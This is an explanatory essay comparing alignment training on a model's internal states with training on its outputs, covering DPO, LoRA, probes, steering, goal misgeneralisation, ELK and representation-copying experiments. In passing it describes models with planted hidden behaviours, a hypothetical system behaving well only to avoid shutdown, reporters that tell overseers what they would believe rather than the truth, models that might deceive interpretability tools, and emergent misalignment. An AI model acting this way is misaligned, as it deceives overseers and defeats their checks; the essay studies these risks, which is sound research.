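# Whether aligning a model's internal states generalises further than training its outputs

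## What does the claim say?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. To turn one into an assistant, a company first trains it on an enormous amount of writing, then trains it further to give honest, helpful and safe answers. Researchers call this second stage alignment. Usually, people or other programs judge the model's answers, and training makes the answers they rate highly more likely. A smaller group of researchers instead judges the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. Some of them think that good behaviour taught this way carries over better to situations unlike the training examples.

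### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" The model should answer that the capital is Canberra instead of agreeing.

The model first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so that the vector holds a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. This running total has the name residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, layer ℓ does this:

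$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the message, and the MLP term transforms the vector at each token separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the stream with the attention term already added. For example, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token. In the Australian case, "No" should score higher than "Yes".

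A model's internal states are the vectors at every layer and every token. Papers also call them activations, hidden states or representations. They exist only while the model runs, and they differ for every message. The weights are the numbers in the matrices the model computes with, and they change only when someone trains the model.

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats.

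### Three ways to train on outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the good answer, which here is the sentence about Canberra. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each token of that sentence.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, while penalising it for moving too far from the original model.

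Their own method, DPO, does without the separate reward model. Each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the copy. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the Canberra answer and halves that of the agreeing one, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.626.

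The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to text, so two models that assign the same probabilities to the same answers have the same loss, even if their layers produce different vectors. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning, and of reinforcement learning when the reward depends only on the text.

Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so experimenters often train a small add-on. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix $W_0$ and learn two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it, so that an input $x$ now gives

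$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

A square matrix 4,096 wide has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter with an inner width of 8 adds 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. A loss on either outputs or internal states can train the adapter. In both cases, changing the weights also changes the internal states, because the layer adds the vector $BAx$ to what it would otherwise compute.

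### Directions, probes and steering

To put internal states into a loss, a trainer needs some idea of what they mean. The most common view is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. To look for the direction from agreeing with the user to correcting them, a trainer can collect the states at some layer for many answers of each kind, average each group, and subtract the agreeing average from the correcting one. The resulting vector is a candidate for that direction, and a new state's component along it is a rough measure of whether the model is leaning towards correcting or agreeing.

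Researchers have not settled how literally to take the idea that models represent concepts as straight-line directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings. Other researchers have found concepts that do not lie along straight lines. Even when a direction has been shown to affect a behaviour, the model may also represent that behaviour elsewhere.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as deception, from a model's internal states. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took a model with a planted hidden behaviour and built a probe from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored above 99 percent, where chance is 50, at separating prompts that triggered the behaviour from prompts that did not, even though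 the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the internal states, and the model may not use it.

Steering partly settles that because it intervenes on the model's internal states. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to those states, leaving the weights unchanged, and observes the effect on the text. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with a direction for refusing requests and could strongly raise or lower the refusal rate.

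### The hypothesis

*Representation Preference Optimization*, a 2024 code repository by M. J. Clark (under the name wassname), states the claim in a testable form. It hypothesises that a model trained by optimising the internal states associated with preferred behaviour "will generalize further to new tasks" than one trained with DPO to optimise preferences over outputs. The repository's slogan is that alignment works more generally on thoughts than on actions, where "thoughts" means internal states and "actions" means output probabilities.

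Clark starts from ordinary preference pairs. In the repository's toy example, "2+2", the chosen answer is 4 and the rejected answer is 2. Clark runs both answers through the unmodified model and subtracts the rejected answer's internal states from the chosen answer's at each layer to get a preference direction. Clark then trains a LoRA adapter on one of several losses that use these states, with DPO as the baseline. Clark calls the project a work in progress and describes the experiments as guesses about how best to represent and intervene in states that nobody yet understands well.

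A thought experiment about hiring motivates the claim. Alice and Bob perform identically at work. Alice sincerely holds the organisation's values, including truthfulness, while Bob acts on them out of professionalism. If the job changes, many people would expect Alice to keep acting on her principles, but would be less sure about Bob.

That seems right about Alice and Bob, but the employer in the story knows who is who, and a trainer doesn't. A trainer who scores internal states has vectors and a theory about which vectors go with sincerity. Training on that score might produce Alice, or it might produce a Bob whose vectors resemble hers. So the thought experiment supports the view that having the right internal states is valuable, but leaves open whether scoring internal states is a good way to get the right ones.

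### Claims that sound alike

"Aligning internal states generalises better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for another.

**The loss depends on internal states.** This is Clark's hypothesis. Newer work also trains this way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes a model against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, refitting the probes as the model changes. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe readings as the reward in reinforcement learning to make a model's claims more factual. A probe objective does not specify what a good response looks like. In the Australian case, it can penalise the internal states that go with agreeing, but it does not specify that the correct answer is Canberra.

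Steering means editing a model's internal states while it runs. In a well-known claim about steering, Alex Turner reported that contrastive activation addition, a method that adds averaged directions to a model's internal states, generalised better than fine-tuning on a Llama 2 chat model. If this holds up, it would support using directions. But the method finds those directions by averaging differences over contrasting prompts, without training on a loss on internal states, so the result cannot show what such training would do.

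Steering and training overlap, though. Turner points out that steering amounts to changing some of the model's weights, namely a bias term, the constant that a layer adds. Other methods combine the two. Barez and colleagues describe steering vectors fitted by optimisation, and a technique that adds a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model picks up less of the trait. Some of Clark's own variants keep the DPO loss and use the preference direction only to restrict the resulting updates. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining models, wants to use such tools to shape what a model learns from each training example, which could count as either steering or training.

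**The model ends up with good internal states, however it got them.** This is the reading that the story about Alice supports, but it is close to true by definition. The next token depends on the final vector, so a model that behaves better in a new situation nearly always has different internal states there. The claim is informative only if someone can identify the good states without looking at the behaviour.

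The claim also does not favour training on internal states, because output training changes them too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods of preference training across three model architectures. Two of the methods tended to make preferences easier to recover from internal states with a simple probe, and two, including DPO, often made it harder. The remaining two largely preserved the original geometry. Output losses can evidently change a model's internal states in quite different ways, depending on their exact form.

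In practice, the two kinds of training differ in what the loss depends on, not in whether they change the model's "inside" or "outside". An experimenter can keep the model, the preference pairs and the adapter the same, train once with a loss on internal states and once with a loss on outputs, and see which version behaves better on unfamiliar data. The result could count against the hypothesis.

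### What "generalises further" means

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training examples. If a model is trained on questions about capital cities from confident but mistaken users, for example, more of those questions are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, and *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) adds the condition that the trainer has no access to them during training, with or without labels. The generalisation gap is the drop in good behaviour from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data.

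The gap between a method's scores on familiar and unfamiliar data can mislead on its own. If one method scores 95 percent on familiar data and 70 percent on unfamiliar data, and another scores 80 and 65, the second has the smaller gap but is worse on both. A model that answers at random has no gap. "Generalises further" therefore has to mean behaving better on unfamiliar data, and the familiar scores are needed to check that both methods learned what they were trained to do.

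It also matters what the data are unfamiliar in. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts the language-processing literature into six types of generalisation, among them generalisation across tasks, across languages and across subject domains. For alignment, these are the shifts that seem to matter most, applied to the confident user:

- A new topic. The user is wrong about a drug dose.
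- A new task. The user wants feedback on a business plan with a hole in it, and there is no factual question to get right.
- A new language. The same mistake about Sydney arrives in Spanish.
- Adversarial wording. The user offers the model a reward for agreeing, or wraps the request in a role-play.
- Higher stakes. The confident user is an engineer about to override a safety check.

Clark borrows test data from Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, who built 69 such shifts in eight categories. They worked with reward models, which choose the better of two answers and write nothing themselves. To keep a failure to transfer apart from plain inability, they divide a model's accuracy on the new data by the accuracy it can reach after training on data of the new kind. (A model with little Spanish will do badly in Spanish for a dull reason.)

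On this measure, a model that had learned to judge Python programs reached 87 percent of its potential on questions about American history. Yet models trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Difference in subject matter predicted difficulty poorly, and the hard cases were those where following instructions no longer coincided with something that usually accompanies it, such as sounding like typical internet text. In-distribution accuracy was also a poor predictor. On the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning averaged 94 percent accuracy in-distribution, but out-of-distribution it gained only 4 percentage points over no training, when full use of the model's abilities would have gained about 48.

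Higher stakes are the hardest item on the list to test, because in the cases that matter most, often nobody can check the answer or safely run the test. Clymer and colleagues propose testing analogous cases instead. If a training method generalises from easy mathematics to hard mathematics, or from pursuing goals in benign ways to giving up power when it should, that is some reason to expect it to work where checking is impossible, though how strong a reason depends on how good the analogy is.

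Training a model on one value can also change its behaviour on others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. Their score is the share of the remaining possible improvement on one value that training on another achieves, and it is negative when the training does harm. They then tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the scores, while the best measures based on the model's internal states reached 0.45. This is evidence that internal states help predict which other values training will affect. However, the study trained models only on outputs, using supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so it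 does not test whether training on internal states would generalise further.

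## Why might training internal states carry further?

The repository by wassname goes almost straight from the story of Alice and Bob to the hypothesis. Filling in the steps between them gives an argument with four premises:

1. Many different internal computations produce the same outputs on the training data.
2. Those computations can produce different outputs on new inputs.
3. Internal states show which computation is running, and they carry more information per example than a preference label.
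4. Models reuse concepts across contexts, so changing one concept changes behaviour in many places.

If all four premises hold, scoring internal states lets a trainer choose among the computations that fit the data, which scoring outputs cannot do. The evidence for the first two premises is good. The last two are less certain, partly because the best evidence for them comes from models trained on outputs.

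### Same score, different behaviour

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state the first two premises in general form in *Goal Misgeneralization*. If two settings of a network's weights both produce networks that do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, the training score can't distinguish them. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

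In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still played competently, but they generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

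In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, in levels where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to gather keys they had no use for. In a maze, agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because the training reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered.

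In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen in language models without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression. Each expression had two unknown variables, whose values had to be requested. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?"

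As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples give little idea of how common it is. A more recent experiment suggests that training reaches fewer of the possible solutions than the first premise might lead one to expect. It studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They varied how the step size changed during training, looking for a run that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better on unrelated questions. They found no meaningful case, and the differences between runs shrank as they added test questions.

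Narrower solutions do seem to exist. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that training reaches broad misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment. So the number of computations that fit the data may matter less than which one is easiest for training to reach, and an internal loss also has an easiest solution.

### Alice, Bob and the vault

Alice and Bob are two solutions with the same training score. Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying version of this pair. One system does the task as its designers intended, while the other pursues a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave well throughout training.

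In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a precise problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine. To forecast that footage accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The trainer therefore adds a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

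People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, and two different reporters fit those answers perfectly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ when the tampering is too good for a person to notice. If the people who label the easy cases make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

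ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The reporter already has full access to internal states, but that access doesn't determine which reporter training will find as long as the loss depends only on the reporter's answers.

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that preference training gives language models something shallower than Bob's professionalism. He thinks it leaves unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts, so further training on a few malicious examples can bring them back. It also generalises only to similar requests. A model that has learned to refuse a question about building a bomb will probably refuse one about building a missile, but it may comply when the prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, for instance by presenting the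 request as a student's debate preparation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes wrote down a safety concern and then supplied the harmful content anyway.

This supports half of Clark's case. But Millière doesn't recommend scoring internal states. He thinks methods that intervene on a model's internals make attacks harder without preventing them, and greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. In his view these methods are also brittle, because they interrupt the patterns that accompany openly harmful content, and an attacker can hide the harm behind a competing norm. He would instead train models to deliberate about conflicts between norms. The method he finds most promising, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, is a form of output-level training because it rewards written reasoning about safety policies.

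Output training might even produce an Alice. The essay *load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* proposes rewarding outputs that are more likely to come from authentically good people than from people who merely signal virtue. This could not work in the thought experiment, which stipulates that Alice and Bob perform identically. But real answers are long, and a sincere one will often differ in wording from a merely professional one. It is unclear how much of that difference a rater can detect.

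### How much do internal states reveal?

Shah and colleagues' account of misgeneralisation assumes that models are scored only on their outputs. They say that tools for examining a model's computation might let a trainer select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but that training could then produce a model that deceives those tools as well. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum essay, also argues for including internal measures in training, because rewarding good outputs doesn't guarantee anything about the process behind them.

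The argument that internal states provide more information than labels is weaker than it sounds. A preference label is one bit, while a model the size of Gaperon computes about 131,000 numbers per token in its residual stream alone. But most of those numbers have nothing to do with the trait in question. And although output training uses one-bit labels, gradient descent on the DPO loss computes a separate change for every trainable weight.

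Anyone who has the answers, the labels and the starting model can compute Clark's preference direction, and a trainer who uses DPO has all three. So the direction adds no information about the trainer's wishes beyond what the labels and the model already contain. It can still favour some solutions over others by pushing the model along an axis that already separates the two answers.

A broad change in behaviour may not need a detailed training signal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect advice in one narrow domain at a time. The only signal was one number per answer, yet training in many of these domains made the model misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers suggest that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has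 a representation of it.

Internal states can also point to the wrong computation. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic was the natural place to look for an agent's goal, and its estimates suggested that the goal was the end wall. They were highest there, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agents passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached it. The critic's proxy for the goal was different from the one that governed the agents' movements.

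*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes trained to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B, a language model, would choose. The probes kept working when a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, changed the model's preferences or gave it a new persona. Steering the model with the probes had a statistically significant but weak effect. A measure can therefore generalise well as a predictor and still give a trainer little influence over the model.

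### One concept, many behaviours

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each version became broadly misaligned. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning and tested them by steering. Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly. One of them, which the researchers call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed their misalignment.

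*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* shows that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. This adapter can only add multiples of one vector to a layer's output, so the whole change in behaviour started from one direction at one place in the network. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted internal states in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. The states before fine-tuning also accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in how aligned the model's answers were after fine-tuning.

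However, all of these experiments trained on outputs. If a concept is shared across contexts, ordinary fine-tuning can change it without anyone first finding its direction. This can reduce misalignment as well as cause it. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 benign examples. Reuse of concepts explains why some training generalises broadly, but it favours an internal loss only if that loss reaches the right concept more reliably than training on outputs does.

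Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to surface properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a model almost at once, but this stopped when the experimenters evened out response lengths, and the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The evidence for stable internal signatures was limited. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why narrow data generalise so broadly as an open question, and cites work in which measured misalignment shifted substantially when different judges scored the same outputs.

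### A worked example

The following model is an invention, small enough to solve by hand. It has two internal features, $a$ for a harmful request and $b$ for a rude one, and it computes a refusal score:

$$s = w_a a + w_b b$$

A score of 1 means refuse and 0 means comply. In the training data, every harmful request is also rude and every harmless one is polite, so $a = b$. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the correct answer.

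Any weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only harm and (0, 1) use only rudeness, but both give the same loss. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes both weights equally at every step, because the two features are always equal, and it stops at (0.5, 0.5). A polite harmful request then scores 0.5, and so does a rude harmless one.

We can also use the same data to compute a direction, which is the difference between two average internal states. The average is (1, 1) for requests the model should refuse and (0, 0) for the others, so the direction is (1, 1). If we scale positions along it so that the training refusals score 1, a polite harmful request again scores 0.5. Training the model to move along this direction would teach it to treat rudeness as half of what makes a request harmful.

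The result is worse if the model represents rudeness twice as strongly, so that $b = 2$ for a rude request. Output training from zero then ends at (0.2, 0.4), and a polite harmful request scores only 0.2. The direction becomes (1, 2), and the request's score along it is also 0.2. In this toy model, both methods rely more on the more prominent feature.

We can fix this by collecting pairs of requests that differ only in harm, such as a polite harmful request and a polite harmless one. The difference between their internal states is (1, 0), and a polite harmful request scores 1 along that direction. But the same pairs also fix output training. Fitting them requires $w_a = 1$, and the original data require that the weights add up to 1, so the only solution is (1, 0). The improvement therefore comes from the new pairs, not from switching from outputs to internal states.

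### What an internal loss leaves open

An internal loss also has gaps in a real model, which has more than two features. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of using the predictor's internals to favour the honest reporter, and found a possible failure for each. One was to reward the reporter for relying on early stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor should compute what happened to the diamond before it computes the final footage. But a robber might tamper with the camera first, and steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor can then compute that no human will notice before it computes that the diamond is gone, and a reporter that answers as early as possible will report that the diamond is safe.

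*ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A reporter can satisfy this by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage, so its answers depend on the state but reveal nothing about the diamond. These are worst-case arguments, and Christiano and colleagues accept any possible counterexample, however unlikely. The arguments therefore show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't establish what usually happens.

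The effect of an internal loss also depends on the layer where it is applied. If the loss applies to layer 16 of 32, the remaining 16 layers can undo the change or draw on related information stored along other directions. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* points out that rotating a representation slightly is far easier for gradient descent than changing a large circuit. A trainer can instead apply the loss at every layer, but the last layer's vector directly determines the token probabilities, so a loss there has nearly the same effect as a loss on outputs. Any distinctive effect of an internal loss therefore has to come from the middle of the network, where later layers can still work around it.

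The chosen direction may also only correlate with the trait. In Clark's example of 2 + 2, the difference between the states for "4" and for "2" reflects which digit the model has just read as well as which answer is right. The repository includes various transformations meant to reduce the dominance of information about the tokens themselves in the internal states. Averaging over many sums would cancel out the particular digits but not anything that regularly goes with right answers, such as greater length or a more confident tone, just as averaging didn't separate harm from rudeness.

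### What the internal target adds

Any gain from an internal loss therefore depends on the information its target adds beyond the training data. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that, in machine learning generally, practitioners may need to supply something extra to choose between patterns that explain the data equally well. Two experiments did this by changing the training levels or episodes, without involving internal states. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a game where shields are useful only while monsters are present. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this.

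Changing the training objective can also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces average reward with regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns in an environment and the most it could have earned there. Training then concentrates on the environments with the largest gap, which tend to be those where a proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when an agent approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

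This requires the trainer to think of the right variation, or at least to have a generator of environments that can produce it, which Shah and colleagues consider the hard part. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever its user prefers. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

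Defenders of internal training can reply that the extra information may be easy to obtain. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), for example, gets a training signal by inserting two contrasting words, "honest" and "dishonest", into template sentences, without anyone labelling answers. Because the paired prompts differ in only one word, everything else about them stays fixed, including correlations that the trainer never noticed. A pretrained model has also been trained on plenty of text in which harm and rudeness occur separately, so it may already represent them separately even if they always occur together in the fine-tuning data. A direction taken from that wider range of text would supply the distinction that the fine-tuning data lack.

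That seems to me the best argument for the hypothesis, but some of the benefit goes to output training as well.

In the worked example, gradient descent preserves the initial difference between the two weights. If pretraining leaves $w_a$ 0.6 higher than $w_b$, output training on the same flawed data ends with $w_a = 0.8$ and $w_b = 0.2$, and a polite harmful request scores 0.8. A trainer can also use the two contrasting words without an internal loss, by instructing the model to be honest, collecting its answers and fine-tuning on them without the instruction.

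The case for an internal target is stronger where nobody can write or check the right answers, as with the hard questions about the vault. Contrasting "honest" with "dishonest" still yields a direction there, but whether it is the right one depends on what the model associates with "honest". The direction may correspond to reporting what the model represents as true, or to saying what a sincere person who had seen only the footage would say. The two give the same answer on every question that people can check.

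## How can internal states be trained?

A loss on internal states needs something to compare them with. That can be another model's states, the same model's states in a different context, or a direction. Most methods keep an ordinary output loss and add the internal one to it:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \lambda L_{\text{internal}}$$

Setting λ to zero gives plain output training, so an experimenter could in principle measure the internal term's effect by changing only λ. But the internal term usually uses extra information, such as a second model or a set of translations, and a fair baseline needs that information too, as in the worked example.

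### Copying another model's states

Suppose some model, the teacher, already has the property the trainer wants. The trainer runs the teacher and a student on the same text and penalises the squared distance between their states at layer ℓ, averaged over N inputs:

$$L_{\text{internal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the student's weights, which training changes. The teacher's weights stay frozen.

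This can transfer something that copying outputs does not. Yang and Park (2026) found this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 small transformers on statements such as the distance between two cities. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Each city appeared as an arbitrary number, without coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

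Before fine-tuning, the models' losses were all within 5 percent of one another. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89 percent of the familiar kind of question correctly, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Differences in the seed alone produced this pattern, which the first two premises of the argument predict.

Yang and Park then took one of the best models as a teacher and two poor ones as students. They first trained the students on more ordinary pretraining text while pulling their layer-5 states towards the teacher's, and kept doing so while fine-tuning them on the angle task. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 10 and 8 percent to 28 and 27 percent. For an output-level baseline, they trained the same students to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, using the same text and number of steps. The students agreed with the teacher more often,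 but their accuracy was only 7 percent, about what guessing would give. With five times the weight on the matching loss, they reached 11 and 10 percent.

They also tried students whose pretraining had never related a city in the Americas to a city anywhere else. These students had learned two separate maps. Fine-tuning such models on the missing relations did not join the maps, and accuracy stayed around 11 percent. Copying states from a teacher that had seen both groups together raised accuracy to 32 percent, while copying the teacher's outputs gave 8 percent.

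One reason may be that the students already agreed with their teachers on about 80% of next tokens, so they had little left to learn from the outputs on that text, while their internal maps were still very different from the teachers'. This is better evidence for the third premise, that internal states carry more information per example, than a count of the numbers in the residual stream.

It also works in real, though small, language models. The developers of Pythia released ten versions of it at each of two sizes, identical except for the random seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these on text about 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries, which gave every person's city and every city's country. For 240 of the people, the text also included the two-hop question of which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on that question for the other 160 people, where a random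 guess had a 5 percent chance of being right.

At 410 million parameters, the weaker of two students scored 0.278 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 0.47 and 0.56 when its states at layer 20 or 22 (of 24) were pulled towards a teacher's. Part of that gain did not depend on the teacher, since a control run reached 0.344 to 0.417 by pulling the student towards its own original states, which only stops fine-tuning from disturbing them. Pulling the other student towards the teacher's states raised its score from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55, and the control did not help it at those layers. Copying the teacher's outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though student and teacher ended up agreeing on 92 to 96 percent of next tokens.

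The internal loss did clearly better in this matched comparison, but only with the right settings. At layer 16, the teacher added little beyond the control. An earlier sweep at layers 8 and 12, with heavier weights on the internal loss, had failed, with one setting scoring 0.28 against the control's 0.40. After seeing those results, Yang and Park moved to deeper layers and lighter weights. They also report each run's best score at any point in training, which slightly inflates every method's results.

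The bigger limit is that the experiment was about putting two facts together, an ability a model can have without being honest or harmless. The method also requires a teacher whose internal states are already right, and for alignment, usually nobody has such a teacher.

### Copying the geometry

A teacher would be easier to find if it could be smaller than the student, or if someone had trained it for a different task. Squared distance makes this awkward because it compares two vectors number by number. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, compare patterns of similarity instead. Given a batch of inputs, the teacher represents some as close together and others as far apart, and the student learns to arrange them in the same way. Let $U$ and $V$ hold the teacher's and the student's states, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. The loss is

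$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\bigl(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(U,V)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(U,V) = \frac{\lVert V^\top U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^\top U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^\top V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when the two patterns match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two models can have vectors of different widths, and rotating all the student's vectors together changes nothing. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Pogoncheff and Beyeler state the idea behind this: properties such as safety and robustness lie partly in the structure of a model's internal space, as well as in its outputs and in particular directions.

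Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In one experiment, the teacher was trained on a ten-category dataset with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and the student was trained on a hundred-category dataset of clean images only. The test used four other kinds of corruption. BIRD closed 32.6 percent of the gap between the untreated student and one trained directly on corrupted images, while the next best method closed 16.2 percent. Copying the vectors themselves at the same layers, through a learned linear map, did worse in every setting. A small teacher also helped students with up to 25 times as many parameters.

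The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, but none trained the student to copy the teacher's outputs on the student's task, because a teacher with ten categories has no outputs for a hundred. This is an argument for the method, since internal states are sometimes all that a teacher and a student have in common. However, the teacher had also learned about corrupted images, and the student's own training data contained none.

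GPT-2, an old language model that comes in several sizes, allowed a fairer comparison. The smallest version was the teacher, and the medium and large versions were students trained on its predicted probabilities, with or without the CKA term. On science questions, the medium student closed 16 percent of the gap with the term and 8 percent without it, while the large student closed 24 percent with it and 18 percent without. On commonsense questions, the term made the medium student worse (43 percent with it, 47 without) and the large student slightly better (68 percent with it, 66 without). On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the students did not beat the weak teacher with or without the term.

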